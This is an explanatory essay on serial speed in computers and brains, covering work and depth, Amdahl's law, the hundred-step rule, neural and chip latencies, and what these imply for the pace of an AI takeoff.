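# Serial speed in computers and brains, and what it implies for AI takeoff

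## What is serial depth, and why is it different from computing power?

Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must happen one after another because each step needs the result of the one before. Electronic computers have much higher serial speed than brains. A transistor, the tiny switch that computer chips are made of, changes state millions of times faster than a nerve cell fires. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued from this gap that if machines come to think as people do, they could think thousands or millions of times faster, and AI could then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

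Serial speed is different from computing power, which people usually measure as the total number of operations a machine performs per second. The difference matters little for some jobs, but on others a machine with enormous computing power finishes no sooner than a modest one.

### Two jobs of a million steps

One person adding up a million numbers with a calculator needs 999,999 additions. Half a million people can finish much sooner. Each adds one pair of numbers, which leaves half a million subtotals. Half of the people then add those subtotals in pairs, and so on, until only the total remains after 20 rounds. *Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter by Blelloch and Maggs, opens with a small version of this method, in which 16 numbers take 15 additions in 4 rounds.

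Now suppose the job is to square a number, divide the result by a fixed number (the modulus), keep only the remainder, and repeat the process a million times, squaring the latest remainder each time. Starting from 3 with a modulus of 55, the first remainders are 9, 26, 16 and 36. This job also contains about a million operations, but a second person with a calculator can't speed it up, because each squaring needs the previous remainder. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed using such a chain, with a far larger modulus, to lock a message so that nobody could read it until a computer had worked on it for a set time. Two computers could not solve the puzzle in half that time.

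Computer scientists call the total number of operations in a computation its work. Its serial depth is the number of operations in the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* (Blelloch and Dhulipala, 2018) defines both this way but calls the second "depth"; other courses call it "span" or "critical path length". The adding job has a work of 999,999 and a serial depth of 20, while the squaring job has 1,000,000 for both. Dividing work by depth shows roughly how many processors a job can keep busy, which is about 50,000 for the addition and one for the squaring.

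Strictly speaking, depth is a property of a method, not of a problem. Adding the same million numbers by keeping a running total takes a chain of 999,999 dependent steps. Extra work can sometimes shorten the chain. The usual way to find a name in a sorted list of a million is to look at the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons in a row. Blelloch and Dhulipala describe an alternative for machines with many processors. It compares the name with about 1,000 evenly spaced entries at once, which narrows the search to a block of about 1,000, and then compares the name with every entry in that block at once. The depth falls from about 20 rounds to two, while the number of comparisons rises from about 20 to about 2,000.

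Repeated squaring also has a shortcut, but only for someone who knows the factors of the modulus. The modulus 55 is 5 times 11, and a theorem of Euler's implies that the answer depends only on the remainder when the exponent is divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 40. A million squarings of 3 raise it to the power 2^1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40. The answer is therefore the same as for 3^16, which takes only four squarings and gives 36. Whoever builds a time-lock puzzle can use this shortcut to prepare it quickly, then throw the factors away. Rivest and colleagues could find no faster way to solve the puzzle without the factors than to do the squarings in order, and factoring a large enough modulus takes even longer.

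They wrote only that the process "seems" to be sequential, and cryptographers still have not proved that it is. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) states the claim as a conjecture. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) relies on a standard proof that covers only "generic" algorithms, roughly those that exploit nothing about how the numbers are written down, and assumes the claim holds for the rest. Such gaps are common with serial depth, because it is very hard to show that a problem has no shallow solution, while showing that it has one only takes an example. There are still good theoretical reasons to think that many problems need long chains of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls these problems "inherently serial".

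### Latency and throughput

Work and depth describe the job, while latency and throughput describe the machine. Latency is the delay between starting an operation and having its result. Throughput is the number of operations the machine completes per second, including those it runs in parallel.

Suppose one machine has a single processor that squares a number in one microsecond (a millionth of a second), and a second machine has 1,000 slower processors that each take ten microseconds. The first machine can do one million squarings per second and the second can do 100 million, so by the usual measure, throughput, the second has a hundred times the computing power. It can square a million separate numbers once each in a hundredth of a second, while the first machine takes one second. But squaring one number a million times in a row still takes the first machine one second, while the second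 machine needs ten, because 999 of its processors sit idle and the remaining one is slow.

Serial speed therefore depends on latency. If each step in a chain takes a microsecond, the chain advances by a million steps per second, and adding more processors of the same kind does not change that. Buying more machines can increase throughput almost without limit, but latency is much harder to reduce by spending money.

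The same distinction applies to the links between processors. Blelloch and Maggs separate a network's latency, the time a message takes to cross it, from its bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can send messages into it. High bandwidth helps a processor with a lot to send, but it does little for two processors that must exchange short messages, each waiting for the other's reply.

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips ran a single chain of instructions much faster than the last. Then those gains shrank, and manufacturers put more processors ("cores") on each chip instead. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, estimated that individual cores were by then about 20 times slower than they would have been had their performance kept doubling every 18 months since 2003. Throughput kept climbing, but much of the growth came from doing more things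 at once.

### How long a job takes on many processors

Work and depth together fix the running time within fairly narrow limits. Write W for the work, D for the serial depth, p for the number of processors and T for the number of time steps the job takes. Then, in the form that Blelloch and Dhulipala give:

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the running time. In one time step, p processors can complete at most p operations, so W operations need at least W/p steps. A chain of D dependent operations needs at least D steps, however many processors are available. The running time is therefore at least the larger of W/p and D.

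The right-hand side is an upper bound, and the argument for it goes back to Richard Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). The operations can be sorted into D rounds, so that each operation depends only on earlier rounds. The processors work through one round at a time, sharing out its operations. A round may take several steps, but only its last step can leave processors idle. This idle time adds less than one step per round, so the total is less than D steps above the ideal time of W/p. Brent's own bound is slightly tighter, at D + (W − D)/p.

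For the adding job on 1,000 processors, W/p is almost exactly 1,000 and D is 20, so the job needs at least 1,000 steps and can be done in no more than 1,020. Adding up the rounds gives 1,011 steps. The first round has 500,000 additions and takes 500 steps, the second takes 250, and so on, down to the last eleven rounds, which take one step each. The squaring job needs at least 1,000,000 steps with any number of processors, and Brent's tighter formula gives the same number as the upper limit.

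| Processors | Steps to add a million numbers | Steps to square a number a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Even the adding job eventually stops getting faster as you add processors. With 500,000 processors it takes 20 steps, which is its depth, and beyond that point only faster steps will help.

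Real machines are slower than these figures suggest. Brent ignored the time that processors spend fetching data and communicating with each other. As Blelloch and Maggs point out, no real computer gives every processor instant access to a shared memory. Half a million processors passing subtotals around a building would spend most of those 20 rounds waiting for messages to arrive.

### Amdahl's law

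Most real tasks mix parts that a faster machine speeds up with parts that it does not. Amdahl's law gives the result for the whole. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state it in a general form. If a fraction f of a task's original running time becomes S times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for a laboratory test to finish. If the thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, the 90 hours shrink to about 32 seconds, but the test still takes 10 hours. In the formula, f is 0.9 and S is 10,000, so the project's speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.00009), or about 9.99. Making the thinking a million times faster would hardly change this, because as S grows without limit the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which here is exactly 10. To speed up the project a hundredfold,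 thinking would have to make up at least 99% of it to begin with.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who was arguing against machines with many processors. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) contains no equation. Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. This limited the gain from parallel machines to five to seven times, however many processors they had.

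Forty years later, when multi-core chips were common, Hill and Marty used the same reasoning to work out how much one fast core helps. They assumed that a core with four times the circuitry runs only twice as fast. For a program that is 97.5% parallel, on a chip with room for 256 small cores, the best design with identical cores ran 51 times faster than one small core. The best design with one large core and many small ones ran 125 times faster. All the other cores are idle during the sequential part of the program, so speeding up that part is useful even when it takes a disproportionate amount of circuitry.

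Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, but people with faster machines often choose bigger tasks. *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a set of University of Washington course notes, gives the example of computer graphics, where more processors have been used to draw larger and more detailed pictures. As the pictures grow, the parallel part of the work grows faster than the sequential part. Amdahl's formula does not settle whether research would change in a similar way if thinking took far less time but laboratory tests did not.

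### Neurons, transistors and takeoff

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells, often thousands, through contacts called synapses. When the combined input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along a fibre to other neurons. Because a spike and its effects take time, researchers have estimated that anything a brain does in about a second or less takes at most about a hundred neural steps in sequence. They call this the hundred-step rule.

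A transistor is a switch with no moving parts, in which a voltage at one terminal turns a current between two others on or off. Chip designers wire transistors into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. A regular electrical signal called a clock keeps these circuits in step. The clock rate is the number of times the clock ticks per second, which is a few billion in a modern processor.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The length of takeoff matters because it determines how much time people would have to notice a problem and respond.

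### The argument in outline

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have each argued that fast hardware could lead to fast minds, though they differ in the details and in how confident they are. The argument they share has four steps.

1. Components are faster. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.
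2. So thought can be faster. A machine that carried out a person's thinking on such components could finish it in a small fraction of the time. The ratio between the two times is the speedup factor: at a factor of 10,000, a year of thinking takes about 53 minutes.
3. So progress can be faster. Scientists and engineers make discoveries largely by thinking, and a machine that fits years of thought into hours could make them sooner, including discoveries about how to build better AI.
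4. So superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, may arrive quickly. Each improved system would take over the research that leads to the next, and the takeoff could be over in months or less.

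## How many steps in a row can a brain take?

A brain can take roughly 100 steps in a row each second, if a step means that one neuron receives signals from others, fires, and passes its own signal on. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds when the neurons are close together. The rate ranges from about 30 steps per second for very slow neurons to about 400 for very fast ones.

### What one step consists of

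A signal first has to cross a synapse. At most synapses the arriving spike makes one cell release a chemical, which opens channels in the membrane of the next. This takes about a millisecond.

The receiving neuron then adds up its inputs. Its membrane holds electric charge briefly before it leaks away, so inputs that arrive close together build on each other. In the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, the charge takes 10 to 20 ms to leak away in a quiet cell and as little as 5 ms in a busy one. Strong simultaneous inputs can make a neuron fire within a millisecond or two, while weak inputs spread out over time may take 20 ms or more.

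Finally, the spike has to travel. Thin, bare fibres within the cortex carry it at only 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, slower than walking pace. Many longer fibres have fatty insulation called myelin, which raises the speed to roughly 5 to 20 metres per second in much of the brain and to about 120 in the thickest nerves of the body.

| | Fast | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the synapse | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms |
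| Adding up inputs | 1 ms | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Travelling 1 mm or less along a thin fibre | 1 ms | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| Whole step | 2.5 ms | 9 ms | 32 ms |
| Steps per second | 400 | about 110 | about 30 |

These values are rounded, but between neighbouring neurons, adding up the inputs usually takes longest. Over longer distances, travel takes the most time. A spike moving at 10 metres per second takes 10 ms to cross 10 cm of brain, and on a fibre without myelin the same trip would take a third of a second.

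A firing rate is how often a single neuron fires, although people often use it to describe the speed of the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which estimates how much signalling goes on inside a brain, assumes an average of just 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The brain can still take more than two steps in a row each second, because a chain of steps runs through different neurons, each of which may fire only once.

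Peak rates are more relevant. Many cortical neurons can reach 100 to 200 spikes per second in bursts, and some specialised cells can reach several hundred. Writers on AI usually quote the 100 to 200 figure. If a neuron signals by how fast it fires, even at 100 spikes per second the next neuron has to wait 10 ms for a second spike, which is about as long as the total delay in the table.

### The hundred-step rule

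In their 1982 paper *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used these delays to estimate how many steps in a row a brain can take. Neurons need a few milliseconds for each operation, and people do complicated things, such as recognising a face, in a few hundred milliseconds. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must finish the whole job in fewer than about a hundred steps, whereas AI programs of the time needed millions.

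Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do many things at once at every step. They also noted that a neuron can send only a few bits in the time available, so neurons cannot pass each other elaborate messages. A neuron's contribution must therefore depend mostly on which other neurons it connects to. They proposed modelling the mind as a network of many simple units that work simultaneously, an approach they named connectionism.

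The rule excludes many otherwise sensible methods. An adult knows tens of thousands of words and recognises a spoken one in well under a second, so the brain can't be comparing the sound with each word in turn. It could be comparing the sound with every word at once, or halving the list of candidates with each comparison, which would take only about 16 comparisons for 50,000 words.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, thought the rule established very little. They defended the older view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, like the instructions in a computer program. They argued that the rule excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains carry out these operations in the same way as electronic computers. A brain might do in one step what takes a computer thousands of instructions. An introductory page from the University of Hong Kong gives an everyday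 example. Clicking "print" is one step for the person at the keyboard but many for the computer, which has to print each letter.

Chater and Oaksford replied that the constraint still severely limits which algorithms could plausibly describe human thought. They seem to be right about fast tasks. Whatever a theorist counts as one operation, neurons have to carry it out, and they can't take many more than a hundred steps in a row within a second.

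The rule does not limit slow thinking in the same way. Someone proving a theorem reaches an intermediate result, holds it in memory or writes it down, and continues from there. At 10 ms per neural step, an hour of reasoning could in principle include up to 360,000 steps in sequence. Deliberate steps are far slower, though. A person who took ten seconds to square a number and find the remainder would need 116 days without a break to do it a million times.

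The rule also doesn't limit how much the brain does in total. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that total in several ways, including by counting signals. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith took the average neuron to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. AI Impacts had reached a similar count of 18 to 640 trillion. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. After weighing this against the other methods, he judged that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain.

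If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second in 100 successive steps, each step contains about 10 trillion parallel operations. The hundred-step rule is therefore compatible with enormous computing power. Carlsmith estimated the brain's throughput, which doesn't determine its serial speed.

### Timing the brain with photographs

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured how quickly people can do the demanding task of deciding whether a photograph contains an animal. Each photograph was new to the volunteers and appeared for only 20 ms. They had to release a button if there was an animal and keep holding it if not. They were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 ms.

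Reaction times include the time needed to make a movement, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared the average signal from trials with an animal to the average from trials without one. The two began to differ over the front of the head about 150 ms after the photograph appeared. The researchers concluded that by then the brain had done the visual processing the task required.

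A signal passes through roughly ten stages to get from the eye to the parts of the cortex that respond to whole objects. These stages are several layers of cells in the retina, a relay deep in the brain, and then a series of visual areas. The light-sensitive cells at the start take tens of milliseconds. If they take about 50 of the 150 ms, the other nine stages have about 11 ms each. Thorpe and Michel Imbert had already argued in 1989, from earlier timings, that each stage gets only about 10 ms.

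A neuron that fires 100 times a second produces one spike every 10 ms, so most neurons in the chain can fire only once or twice before the next stage has to respond. There is also little time for signals to loop back to earlier stages. Recognising an animal would then take about ten neural steps, well below the hundred that Feldman and Ballard allowed.

Practice does not seem to shorten the chain of processing steps. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on the same set of photographs for three weeks. Afterward, the participants were no faster with those photographs than with new ones.

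Other experiments suggest that a stage can keep working for longer than 10 ms. *The time course of visual processing* describes a version of the animal task in which a second image, called a mask, followed the photograph and interfered with its processing. Accuracy rose quickly as the gap before the mask grew, and levelled off once the gap reached around 40 to 60 ms. Treves et al. (1997) report that face-responsive neurons in monkey cortex convey much of the information about which face the monkey is seeing within a few tens of milliseconds. These findings need not conflict with the 10 ms figure, because a stage can start passing on signals before it has finished. The 10 ms is better understood as the delay between one stage starting and the next one starting.

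Later work has revised the 150 ms estimate both down and up. In a later version of the task, people saw two photographs side by side and looked towards the one with an animal. Their fastest reliable eye movements began after 120 ms, which includes some time to launch the movement. Jeffrey Johnson and Bruno Olshausen argued in *Timecourse of neural signatures of object recognition* (2003) that the early difference measured on the scalp came from simple visual differences between the two sets of pictures. They found a separate signal that tracked recognition better and began 150 to 300 ms after the picture appeared.

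Harder pictures also take longer. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues recorded from monkeys' visual cortex for *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior* (2019). The activity that identified the object appeared about 30 ms later for pictures that the artificial networks of the time got wrong than for easy ones. That is long enough for signals to go round a loop once or twice. Recognition may therefore take twenty or thirty steps instead of ten, still well within the hundred-step rule.

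### Steps inside a single neuron

So far each neuron has counted as one step, but a single neuron may do several things in sequence. A cortical neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. When several inputs arrive close together on a branch, the branch can produce a much larger response than their sum, and then send the result on towards the cell body.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much computation this involves in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They gave a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex many different inputs and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes, to the nearest millisecond, from the same inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors, which largely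 cause the branches' outsized responses, from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

If each neural step contains five to eight smaller ones, 100 steps per second becomes 500 to 800. The smaller steps add no time in the brain, because the cell's branches do them during the few milliseconds in which the cell is adding up its inputs anyway. But a computer that imitates the brain might have to do several operations in a row for every neural step. If this is the only correction, it reduces the roughly million-fold gap in component speeds by less than a factor of ten.

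Even that correction may be too large, because the number of layers depends on the method used to imitate the cell, and another method might need fewer. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same data using a single artificial unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the original networks had millions. The unit updates its memories repeatedly as inputs arrive, so it replaces some of the layers with steps in time.

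Beniaguev and colleagues also imitated a model neuron, not a living one. Some evidence from living tissue suggests that one cell can do the work of more than one layer. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon and colleagues recorded from slices of human cortex and found dendrites that respond most strongly to moderate input and more weakly to stronger input. This would let a branch respond when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. A standard artificial neuron can't do that alone, and a network of them needs at least two layers.

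### Ten bits per second

Measurements of behaviour suggest that the brain is much slower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey in the journal *Neuron*, estimates that people perceive, remember and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits is equivalent to picking one of about 1,000 possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that there are about that many different strings of letters a typist might produce in the next second.

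A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information on average, which gives the typing figure of 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for other skills. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in the position. A cube has about 2^65 possible positions, so this is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. The survey also includes higher values, such as 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for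 reading, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister think the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language.

A whole person conveys about 10 bits per second, about the same as a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

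This estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, so differences in force don't count toward the rate.

The main objection is that this leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* (Zimmer 2024) that the case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks but ignored the unconscious work of standing and walking. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, similarly argues that complex action depends on continuous feedback between sensory and motor systems,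 not just on conscious decisions. The company has a commercial interest in a higher estimate, but the point seems fair, because staying upright is also a task, and small differences in posture affect whether a person succeeds. The figure of 10 bits per second is better treated as the rate of deliberate behaviour than as the rate of the whole brain.

Another objection is that people may absorb far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed, but even if it had adapted perfectly to a world with a narrower range of angles, they would have learned only about two bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain may reflect very little information, though it does not prove that everything people learn unconsciously is equally small.

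Zheng and Meister think much of the gap between the senses and behaviour exists because deliberate thought follows one line at a time. When people face two tasks at once, the second has to wait. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. A shortage of neurons does not explain this, because the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery".

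People switch quickly between the parts of a task. A memory champion memorising a pack of cards recognises each card, stores it and fits it into a story, switching between these tasks every few tenths of a second. At three switches per second, an hour of concentrated work would contain about 10,000 short episodes, each long enough for around 30 neural steps.

Bits per second don't measure how many of these steps a line of thought needs. The solution to a time-lock puzzle may be only about 2,000 bits long, but without the factors of the modulus, nobody knows a faster way to find it than doing millions of squarings in a row. A mathematician may think for a week and report one bit, that a conjecture is true. The tasks in the survey mostly involve taking in or giving out information with little reasoning in between, so they measure how fast people can exchange information with the world, not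 how long a chain of thought they can complete.

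## How many steps in a row can a computer take?

A computer can take a few billion steps in a row each second when each step is one simple operation inside a processor, and a few hundred thousand when every step needs data from several chips. A brain takes about 100 steps in a row each second.

### From one transistor to several chips

A modern transistor switches in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). A logic gate, a small group of transistors that computes something like "both inputs are on", takes roughly 10 picoseconds because it also has to charge the wires that lead to the next gates. Arithmetic takes many gates in a row, so designers divide it into clock cycles. In each cycle, a signal passes through perhaps 15 or 20 gates, and the processor then stores the result. At 5 GHz, or five billion cycles per second, a cycle lasts 200 picoseconds.

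An addition usually takes one cycle, and multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes about three. A chain that only uses numbers already inside the processor can run at more than a billion steps per second, but few useful computations can go long without reading from memory. Reading from the nearest cache, a small fast memory on the same chip, takes four or five cycles. Reading from main memory, which is on separate chips, takes 80 to 100 nanoseconds, or up to 500 cycles. If each value read from main memory gives the address of the next, the processor completes only about 10 million steps per second and is idle nearly all the time.

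The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so the chips that run them have to exchange results constantly. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) timed these exchanges on NVIDIA's GB200 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Writing a value into another chip's memory took 0.792 microseconds. They then calculated the minimum time for an "all-reduce", in which every chip receives the sum of the partial results from all the chips. Each chip has to read its own value from cache (0.306 microseconds), send it (0.792) and read the values that arrive (0.306), for a total of 1.404 microseconds. With four chips, their new program averaged 2.37 microseconds for small messages, compared with 11.0 for an older standard method.

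| Operation | Typical time | How many fit into a 10 ms neural step |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a transistor | 1 picosecond | 10 billion |
| Passing through a logic gate | 10 picoseconds | 1 billion |
| One clock cycle at 5 GHz | 0.2 nanoseconds | 50 million |
| Multiplying two 64-bit numbers | 0.6 nanoseconds | 17 million |
| Reading from the nearest cache | 1 nanosecond | 10 million |
| Reading from main memory | 100 nanoseconds | 100,000 |
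| Writing to another GPU | 0.8 microseconds | 13,000 |
| Adding up results from four GPUs | 2.4 microseconds | 4,200 |

The first six times are round figures for a fast desktop processor. The computer is 50 million times faster than a neuron if a step is a clock cycle, but only about 4,000 times faster if each step requires chips to combine their results.

Newer chips do not always shorten the slowest steps. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured an all-reduce of one kilobyte on three models of NVIDIA GPU. It took 2.54 microseconds on the H100, 2.46 on the H200 and 3.33 on the much newer B300, even though the B300's links carry twice as much data per second as the H100's. Part of the delay comes from the signals that chips often exchange to confirm that all are ready before they read each other's data. On the B300, one round of these signals took 4.33 microseconds, longer than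 the whole all-reduce. Wang and colleagues instead attached proof of readiness to each block of data, which cut the time for an all-reduce by a median of 28.8% compared with the best existing program.

Heavy parallel use can also slow individual steps. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found that reads from a GPU's fast shared memory take longer as more groups of threads use it at once.

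### Why clock rates stopped rising

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kHz, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By 2004 Intel's Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz, about 5,000 times faster. Had that pace continued, clock rates would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2026, and a tick would be shorter than the delay of a single gate. Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* reports that an Intel chip from ten years after the Pentium 4 had eleven times as many transistors but ran at only 4.4 GHz. Forecasters had once expected about 30 GHz by 2010.

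Until then, chipmakers had relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. The power a circuit uses is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while f can rise by a factor of about 1.4. Each transistor then uses about half as much power and takes up about half the area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square centimetre than before.

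Horowitz (2014) explains that chipmakers broke the rule by lowering voltage too slowly and raising clock rates too fast. In the 1990s, voltage fell roughly with the square root of transistor size, and clock rates rose roughly with its inverse square. In the same example, V² falls only to 0.7 times its previous value and f doubles. Each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation.

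Lowering the voltage further would also have made transistors leak more current. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and it needs a lower threshold to stay fast at a lower supply voltage. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage current about tenfold, and a chip with a hundred million transistors can waste much of its power this way.

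The 2004 Pentium 4 gave off up to 115 watts from about one square centimetre of silicon, more than ten times the heat per unit area of a kitchen hotplate. Cooling a much hotter chip would have been expensive, so manufacturers used their extra transistors for more cores instead of a faster clock. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described power as the limit on further growth in performance.

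Clock rates have risen only slightly since. The highest factory setting for a desktop processor is 6.2 GHz, on Intel's Core i9-14900KS, according to PC Games Hardware's *Zen 6*. That is about 60% above the Pentium 4 of 2004. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022, and in December 2026 TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported a rumour that the next ones will pass 6 GHz. Leaked specifications in Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* put Intel's next desktop chips at up to 5.5 GHz, slower than the i9-14900KS. The GPUs that run large AI models are slower still, at around 2 GHz.

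### How large a fast machine can be

At 5 GHz, a clock tick lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels 6 cm. A signal that has to go out and come back within one tick can therefore reach at most 3 cm, and less in real wires, where signals are slower than light. Large computers avoid this limit by giving each chip its own clock and letting the chips send each other messages. But light in a glass fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so a round trip across a 100-metre hall takes a microsecond, or 5,000 ticks.

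Within a single rack, distance does not yet add much to the delay between chips. Shen and colleagues measured 0.792 microseconds for a write between chips, long enough for light to travel about 160 metres through fibre, and the chips were much closer together than that. Most of the delay comes from the memory systems and the circuits at each end of the link, so engineers may still be able to reduce it.

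In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared how large a brain and a computer could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 ms. Each one-way trip can then take up to 5 ms. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second, or 0.6 metres in 5 ms. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, the figure Bostrom gives.

For an electronic system, Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. This fits a signal travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, which is close to the speed in glass fibre and arguably more realistic than the full speed of light. At full speed, 300,000 km per second, a signal would cover 1,500 km in 5 ms, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres, nearly three times his figure. His conclusion that the electronic system could be about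 18 orders of magnitude larger holds for the lower speed, but at the full speed of light it would be 19.

The calculation favours the brain, because few of its fibres are anywhere near that fast. At a more typical 10 metres per second, a signal covers only 5 cm in 5 ms. A trip across a human brain and back would take about 30 ms.

A planet-sized computer with a 10 ms round trip would also have no advantage in serial speed whenever a step depended on its most distant parts. It could complete only 100 such steps per second, like a brain. A faster machine has to be smaller:

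| Round trip | Round trips per second | Largest diameter, at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 100 | 1,500 km |
| 10 microseconds | 100,000 | 1.5 km |
| 10 nanoseconds | 100 million | 1.5 m |
| 0.2 nanoseconds | 5 billion | 3 cm |

These diameters assume that no time is spent computing at either end. Still, a machine the size of a large data centre could in principle complete 100,000 round trips per second, a thousand times the brain's rate.

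### Fast and narrow, or slow and wide

Heat restricts fast machines more than distance does. Near the top of its range, a processor needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock rate. Power scales as C × V² × f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock rate, so if the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, power grows with the cube of the clock rate. Two cores at half speed then do as much work per second as one core at full speed, using a quarter of the power. Many slow cores therefore give more throughput per watt than a few fast ones, but they don't speed up a long chain of dependent steps.

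Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the physical limits of computing, argues that this is why brains are slow. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts and its top speed at about 1,000 spikes per second. Even at neurons' very low voltages, electronic switches could run about a thousand times faster. But each switch takes energy, and Cannell estimates that the brain already uses close to the minimum per switch. An equivalent circuit running at a megahertz would need about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per unit of surface area as a GPU. At a gigahertz, it would need 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun.

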